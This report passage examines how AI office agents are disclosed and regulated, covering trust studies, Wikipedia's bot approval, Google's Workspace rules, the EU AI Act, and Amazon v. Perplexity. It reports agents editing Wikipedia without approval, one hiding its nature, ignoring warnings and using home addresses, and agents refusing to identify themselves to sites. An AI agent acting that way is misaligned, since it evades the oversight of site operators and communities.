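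Small firms are more likely to lose messages altogether. If a dental practice's agent sends 120 appointment reminders every evening, a limit of 20 an hour would delay the last ones by almost six hours. If a patient's mail provider treats the tag as a sign of spam, the patient may never see the reminder, and the practice finds out when the patient misses the appointment. Both problems shrink if limits and filters apply only to mail for strangers, which a mail provider can identify by checking whether the patient has written to the practice before. The practice could also send the reminders with an ordinary program that fills in a fixed template, which needs no tag because it has no AI model, and keep the agent for replies that take some judgement.

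Recipients lose out when a filter hides something they wanted. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, describes letting assistants from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic decide which emails he needs to see. He thinks they are very good at it, but he tells anyone still waiting for a reply to blame the agent. Siegler doesn't mention provenance tags, but if one of his assistants treated a tag as a sign that a message was unimportant, he could miss a client's question just because the client's agent had sent it. Putting doubtful tagged mail in a folder that the recipient can browse would be safer. If a server refuses a message, it should tell the sender, who can then call the recipient.

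Independent developers lose features and working time. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on Google's new rule for agents, that Peter Liu, co-founder of the financial services platform Compound, has to rebuild the connector that fetches his customers' Google Calendar data. In late November, Smith found that an agent using Google's new Drive server could create a report but couldn't move it to the right folder or share it. A platform could avoid most of these losses by keeping the old route open at full speed until the new one can do the same things.

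The fees will probably cost a small developer much less than rebuilding a connector. From April 2027 Google will charge $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, but each project can make 5,000 requests a day to each app for free, and Google expects more than 99 per cent of developers to stay below that. A developer with 500 customers who each generate 20 Gmail requests a day would make 10,000 requests a day and pay $1 to $5 for them.

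### How people react to disclosed AI use

A badge can also make recipients trust the sender less. In 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people and organisations that disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than those that didn't. The tasks included communication, analysis and art.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes research with more than 5,000 participants and gives three of its findings. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it. Even people who often used AI themselves reacted this way.

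Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by explaining that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so senders can't count on recipients to overlook a tag just because the mail provider adds it automatically. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector.

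Schilke and Reimann looked for the reasons in a second article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), which reports an experiment with written scenarios and a replication. Participants who learned about the AI use considered the work less typical of how people do that job. They then saw the person who had used AI as less committed and less authentic, and trusted them less. If the reaction starts because AI use seems untypical, it may weaken as agents become common in offices.

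Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested something closer to office mail in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026). They showed 547 people a text by someone called JT arguing for remote work, presented as either a workplace email or a social media post. They then told each participant that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to refine it, or that the tool had written it without JT's oversight. Participants found the texts involving AI less trustworthy and less authentic, and were less willing to rely on them. They also thought it important that people disclose AI use, even though they judged texts more harshly when it was disclosed.

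The study by Sahebi and colleagues may overstate the effect of a small badge because it excluded participants who couldn't correctly say who had written the text. Many recipients with busy inboxes would fail that test.

Some of the distrust is about carelessness more than AI. In the survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 15 per cent of respondents described looking for signs of human attention in colleagues' work and losing trust when they found none. A few were annoyed by labels asking them to verify AI-generated content, because the sender had passed the checking on to them. A badge on a draft that nobody had read could give the same impression. Showing that the sender edited the draft might help, although mentioning human review didn't prevent the drop in trust in the Arizona experiments.

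#### Mixed and contrary results

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites two experiments with different results. In the first, from 2019, people read real Airbnb profiles written by humans, and trusted hosts less if their profiles were labelled as written with an AI assistant. The label alone lowered trust, and a false tag on Omar's dictated email could do the same. The second, a larger experiment from 2024, labelled both AI-generated misinformation and human writing as AI-generated. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought the content was.

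The amount of detail in a tag may affect trust. In an experiment with news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures lowered trust but one-line disclosures didn't. Readers still liked having the details available. For email, this favours a short badge that opens a fuller record when the recipient clicks it.

Results from advertising vary too. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that one study found effects in both directions, and that the experiments it reviews used only American, Dutch and British samples. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that disclosures reduced click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. A tag may therefore do much less harm to a delivery notice than to an apology.

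The penalty for disclosing AI use in creative writing is small, but *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that it persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. According to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of that research, disclosure had a significant negative effect in 14 of 16 studies and lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average. The standardised effect was 0.24, which roughly means that a randomly chosen rating without disclosure would be higher than one with disclosure about 57 per cent of the time.

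Incomplete tagging could make things worse by spreading suspicion to untagged mail. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) links the penalty to settings where people believe that AI produced some of the content and humans produced the rest. An inbox where only some agents have tags is one such setting.

All these experiments concern AI's part in making something. None seems to have tested a tag showing that an agent sent words its user wrote, so we can only guess how such a tag would affect trust.

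### The incentive to stay silent

An operator who expects a penalty for declaring an agent has a reason not to declare it. Sahebi and colleagues warn of this incentive, and Schilke and Reimann add that the penalty falls on people who follow the rules even if their work is just as good. The University of Arizona's account of the research describes a choice between a backlash now and the risk of a worse one later.

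Suppose declaring costs an operator *D* in lost trust and delayed mail, and exposure as an undeclared agent costs *E*. If the chance of exposure is *p* and declared agents receive benefits worth *R*, hiding pays when

*pE* < *D* − *R*.

Exposure hurts more than disclosure in the experiments, but by how much is unclear. If *D* is 10 and *E* is 20, the results are:

| Benefits for declared agents (*R*) | Hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below |
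|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 5% |
| 10 | Never |

A recipient's mail server can hardly detect an undeclared agent, so the chance of exposure is probably low for ordinary email. Under these assumptions, the benefits of declaring would have to offset nearly all of its disadvantages. Reducing the disadvantages works just as well as adding benefits, which is another reason not to delay routine mail or penalise it as spam.

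Operators can also make declarations that reveal very little. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) studied how researchers disclose AI use in their papers. Participants often saw disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody verified it. Several preferred to describe their AI use abstractly because they worried about readers' reactions, and one would mention it only "if it was substantial".

Other operators don't think the rules apply to them. The chat network Libera.Chat forbids bots from joining channels without permission, but people kept connecting AI agents. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records emails from several operators who seemed to believe their software was exempt. A clearer rule might help in such cases, where benefits won't help much.

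### Wikipedia's bot flag

Wikipedia rewards operators for declaring their bots, which it defines as programs that edit without a person deciding on each change. Under the English-language site's policy, as it stood in May 2024, the operator creates a separate account whose name makes clear that it is automated, and identifies themselves on the account's page. They then publish a request describing the task, how often and how fast the bot will run, and whether a person supervises it. They must show that the bot is harmless and useful, doesn't waste resources, follows Wikipedia's other policies, explains its edits properly, and performs only tasks that the community supports.

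The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial first. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. If the panel approves the task, the account receives a "bot" flag. Approval covers only that task, so a new task usually needs another request.

The flag relaxes some of the site's technical limits, and flagged bots may edit faster than unflagged ones. It also hides their edits by default from "recent changes", the running list of edits across the site. Otherwise, a bot making the usual maximum of 20 edits a minute would add 1,200 entries an hour, making everyone else's hard to find. Both the operator and the volunteers who check the list therefore benefit when a bot is declared.

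An undeclared bot risks losing its account, because any administrator may block an account that performs automated tasks without approval. The operator may also face sanctions.

A mail provider could copy much of this. An agent that completed a trial without complaints could send more messages per hour and stay out of the spam folder, and recipients could filter its routine notices out of their main inbox. The provider would withdraw these benefits if complaints rose. It should keep its security checks, though, and still deliver the agent's messages without outside images. A traditional bot runs the same code after approval as it did in the trial, but an approved agent may later read an email with malicious instructions and act on them.

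#### AI agents on Wikipedia

The system has offered much less to AI agents. In March 2026 volunteers noticed that an account called TomWikiAssist had been creating articles with AI. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account admitted when asked that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude, and added a disclosure to its user page. An editor blocked it. Gizmodo quotes a later blog post in which the agent called the block fair, because it had not applied for approval.

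An application would probably have failed anyway. Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* describes a stricter guideline that editors then adopted. The guideline lets people use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the AI adds no content of its own. An operator whose agent writes articles therefore gains nothing by declaring it.

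ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu, who blocked TomWikiAssist, considered the editors lucky that it had operated openly, since others have an interest in hiding. Less than two weeks after volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had not disclosed what it was, had ignored warnings and had connected through home internet addresses. They blocked it too, so TomWikiAssist ended up no better off for having disclosed that it was an agent.

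Larger operators have also bypassed the approval process. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit pages without following its rules for bots. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes the foundation's request that AI companies make their systems easy for non-profit websites to identify. The foundation also complained about having to investigate the incidents, which is work that undeclared agents create for everyone else.

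### When the gatekeeper sells its own agent

Unlike the volunteers who approve Wikipedia's bots, Google has a rival product to protect, because it sells agents based on its own AI, Gemini. It also decides what counts as an agent in Workspace and runs the servers those agents have to use. A Google spokesperson said the new rule is meant to safeguard user data and protect the company's infrastructure from "automated misuse", Parekh reports. The spokesperson added that Google's own agents are subject to the same rules.

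Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard, fears that Google's agents will end up with privileges that no others have. He sorts his Gmail with an agent from the startup Instinct and drafts replies with Claude. Liu believes Google wants agents on its own servers so that it can limit what they do. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told other users, "You are in their walled garden," and wrote that his firm might have to leave Gmail.

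Google's security argument is fairly strong. Because the confirmation step runs on Google's server, customers of a small developer get a safeguard that the developer might never have built. Security is a weaker explanation for the fees, although charging heavy users may discourage some misuse.

There is also evidence that Google can favour partners. While Google still reserved sending, replying and forwarding for partners, Smith pointed out that Anthropic's connector for Claude offered all three. An independent developer's agent could only leave drafts, even if the user had granted it the same permissions, and Google hadn't explained who could become a partner. This advantage was short-lived. The episode shows that Google can treat developers unequally, but not that it favours Gemini, since Anthropic competes with Google in AI.

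Google's data rules show its commercial interest most clearly. Smith reports that developers may not use Workspace data to build a competing Workspace product, a rule that has little to do with user safety. Google may also require developers to delete memory indexes and similar records after 30 days. That reduces the damage from a breach, but an assistant that answers questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild its index every month. If Gemini could keep such an index for longer, Google would have a considerable advantage. The spokesperson's statement implies that Gemini can't, but outsiders can't easily check.

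Google could make its promise more credible by publishing its criteria for partner access and letting an independent auditor compare the limits on its own agents with those on everyone else's. Wikipedia, which handles bot requests in public and lets operators appeal refusals, would be a useful model for hearing complaints from developers who think Google has treated them unfairly.

Other companies are also deciding whose agents to admit. In September Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store, while Shopify let it in, and in October large banks began blocking agents from customers' accounts. A tag that names an agent's developer would make it easier to exclude a competitor automatically. The "Agent-of" email field doesn't name the developer, so a mail provider can't use it to single out a rival's product.

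## What the law requires

The law may require an operator to declare an agent even if the operator expects to lose trust by doing so. Some disclosure laws cover content, such as an AI-generated image, and others cover conversation, such as a chat with a customer service bot. Lawmakers have paid much less attention to actions that produce neither, such as opening a file to the public. Disclosure can take the form of a notice for people or a machine-readable mark for software. A provenance tag is a machine-readable mark, so it may not satisfy a law that requires a notice.

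### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 50*, an official online copy of that part of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, contains three duties that matter for office agents:

| Paragraph | What it covers | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Conversation between an AI system and a person | The provider | A notice that the person is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |
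| 50(2) | AI-generated text, images, audio and video | The provider | A machine-readable mark and a way to detect it |
| 50(4) | Deepfakes, and published text on matters of public interest | The deployer | A label that people can see or hear |

A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. If Alice's employer gives her Copilot Cowork, Microsoft is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own agent is both.

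All three duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed other parts of the Act for longer but changed little about these duties. It gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. They got no extra time for the notice in Article 50(1), according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

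The most detailed interpretation of Article 50 of the EU AI Act is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office is responsible mainly where one company provides both the system and the underlying model. The Office would therefore supervise an OpenAI agent built on an OpenAI model, but probably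 not Cowork when it runs on Anthropic's models.

#### The code of practice

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code for marking and labelling AI-generated content (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

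Under the code, providers should generally use several layers of machine-readable marking, which could include metadata and a watermark, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The code covers marks and labels on content but not the notice in Article 50(1), so the developer of an agent that writes to strangers has only the guidelines to work from for that notice.

### An agent's email to a stranger

Suppose Alice's assistant emails Bob, who has never dealt with it, and can respond if he replies. The European Commission regards this as direct interaction, even though the assistant wrote first. It wants agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", which is nearly the definition of a provenance tag. But Article 50(1) only requires that Bob be told he is dealing with an AI, so a provider that left out Alice's name could argue that the Commission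 had added a duty that isn't in the law.

The notice has to be one that Bob will see. The guidelines give the example of an email with an AI label at the top, and they rule out metadata as a substitute. The "Agent-of" header field therefore wouldn't be enough unless Bob's mail program displayed it, which Alice's provider can't ensure. The guidelines also rule out vague terms such as "assistant", so the sender name "Alice's assistant" wouldn't be enough.

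The safest solution for the provider is a visible line in the message, which a mail server or other program outside the model could add. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the Commission wants disclosure built in "at the architecture level" as well as written into the agent's instructions.

AI text needs no notice if people have "properly reviewed and sent" it as the main correspondents. This exception covers the customer reply that Alice reads and sends herself. It probably doesn't cover a message that she approves after one second, since the Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the duty to give notice. An agent that writes under its user's name without a label relies on this exception, which doesn't cover a scheduled message that nobody reads before it is sent.

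The email's text is also AI-generated, so Article 50(2) requires it to carry a machine-readable mark. Omar's dictated email does not need one, because the guidelines exempt content that only transforms a disabled person's own input through assistive technology, on the grounds that the meaning is still theirs.

An accurate label doesn't prove that Alice authorised the message. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store signed statements of an agent's identity and powers. Bob's software could then check the agent's authority, but Article 50 doesn't require this.

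### An agent-drafted report

If the assistant drafts a quarterly report, its provider must mark the text. This remains true if Alice rewrites the summary, because a mixture of human and AI-generated material still counts as synthetic content. If the assistant only corrects her grammar or translates her text, the exemption for standard editing applies. The provider must mark the output if the assistant summarizes her text or rewrites it in a way that changes its meaning, style or intent.

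A narrow exemption also covers internal business documents. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals inside the organisation may use it, and safeguards must keep it there. Instructions for maintaining a machine might qualify, but a quarterly sales report probably wouldn't, even if it never left the company.

Providers can mark content with C2PA manifests, watermarks or other methods. They don't have to preserve the file's full history, but they must make a detection tool available. The European Commission says the marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act therefore gives providers no reason to put the user's name in the file. An employer that wants the name there for accountability needs a separate justification under data protection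 law.

The Commission encourages platforms and others who pass content on to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to. If a conventional PDF converter drops the mark, its maker apparently hasn't broken the rule.

Publishing the report can also create a duty to label it visibly. The Commission's examples of text that needs such a label include AI-manipulated investor reports on a listed company's website. The company can omit the label if somebody has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, so a quick approval isn't enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The duty to add a machine-readable mark applies even if the text has been carefully reviewed.

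### A change to a file's sharing settings

An assistant that shares a confidential file with anyone who has the link changes an access list but generates no text, image, audio or video. The European Commission states that Article 50(2) does not require a mark for actions that people are not meant to perceive directly, such as "a web request or browser action".

Bob probably isn't entitled to a notice either. If the file service sends him a standard notification from a template, he hasn't had a conversation with the agent. But if the agent adds a personal note, the note is AI-generated content, and Bob may well be interacting with the agent if he can reply. The Commission expects agents to identify themselves at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, to the people instructing them. Alice should therefore know that the agent is acting, but Article 50 doesn't require the sharing record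 to distinguish the agent's action from hers.

In the Copilot Cowork attack, the law would not have required a mark for creating the links that worked without a login. It probably would have required one on the Teams message, which contained generated text, but that mark would only have shown that an AI wrote the text, not that an agent sent the message.

### California, China and South Korea

Other disclosure laws also concentrate on content and conversation:

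| Law | What it covers | Notice or mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot disclosure law (2018) | Conversation in which a bot hides what it is to sell something or influence a vote | Notice | In force since July 2019 |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | Images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users | Mark, with an optional visible label | A 2025 amendment moved the start to 2 August 2026 |
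| China's labelling measures (2025) | AI-generated content, including text | Both | In force since September 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2024) | Services that use generative or high-impact AI, and the content they generate | Notice to users and a label on content | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

California's bot law would rarely apply to an office agent. An email about a late delivery isn't an attempt to deceive someone into buying something, and the law defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, so it may not cover private email. The AI Transparency Act doesn't cover text, so it could require a mark on a generated picture in Alice's report but not on the report's text. The mark identifies the AI system and its provider, not the person who used it.

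China's measures do more to deal with missing marks. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata of uploaded files for a mark. They label a file as AI-generated if they find the mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says it is, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only other traces of AI. An office system could use similar categories for untagged messages.

South Korea requires advance notice to a service's users. If Alice's assistant writes to Bob, the notice would most naturally go to Alice as the user, so Bob would have to rely on the label on the content. None of the four laws specifically requires a mark when an agent changes who can open a file.

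### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website's operator may want to know that a visitor is an agent even if no person is there to receive a notice. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through a customer's account.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products wouldn't be authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (text that identifies a browser to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

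#### The arguments

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises Amazon's complaint that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon also argued that the assistant made shopping worse and created privacy weaknesses, and that Amazon had to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers (EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*).

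Perplexity replied that Amazon had suffered no real harm. It also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition in order to promote its own AI tools and show customers more advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The digital rights group EFF argued in support of Perplexity that the company itself doesn't access Amazon's computers, because users operate the tool.

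#### The rulings

On 9 March 2026 a district court in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. It found that the assistant needed Amazon's authorisation as well as customers' permission to use their accounts. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order about a week later and set it aside on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

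The decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reached the same result under the California law and returned the case to the district court. No later ruling seems to have restored the injunction while the case continues.

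The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its anti-hacking claims. It did not establish a general right for agents to conceal themselves, and *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding. Amazon can still try to block agents by technical means. The result might also differ for an agent whose browser runs in its developer's data centre, because the developer's computers would then be contacting Amazon.

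This reasoning could matter for an undeclared agent that clicks through Gmail in Alice's browser. If a court treated Alice as the one accessing Gmail, Google would struggle to use the anti-hacking law against the agent's developer and might have to rely on its contract terms. Article 50 wouldn't help Google either, because it protects people who interact with an AI, not websites that receive requests from one.

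### NIST's guidance on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has shown the clearest official interest in separating agents' actions from people's, though its work here is guidance, not law. Its draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST published the draft in February and invited comments until 2 April.

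The project is meant to let access systems "distinguish between agent and human identities". They would link each agent to the user who gave it authority and log its actions under its own identity. The project would also track where prompts and input data came from, so that software could take their origin into account before allowing an action. This would combine an actor tag with something close to a taint label. The standards under consideration include OAuth and MCP, and one possible use case is an agent that manages calendars and documents for staff.

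In the draft, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to link an action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. They limit the first project to agents inside organisations, where administrators have more control. The project would help Alice's employer keep better records, but it wouldn't help Bob identify a stranger's agent.

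NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In November it was still planning the demonstration project, according to the notice for Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project is meant to produce a practical guide with example systems built from commercial products. Companies could ignore the guide unless a regulator adopted it or a customer wrote it into a contract.
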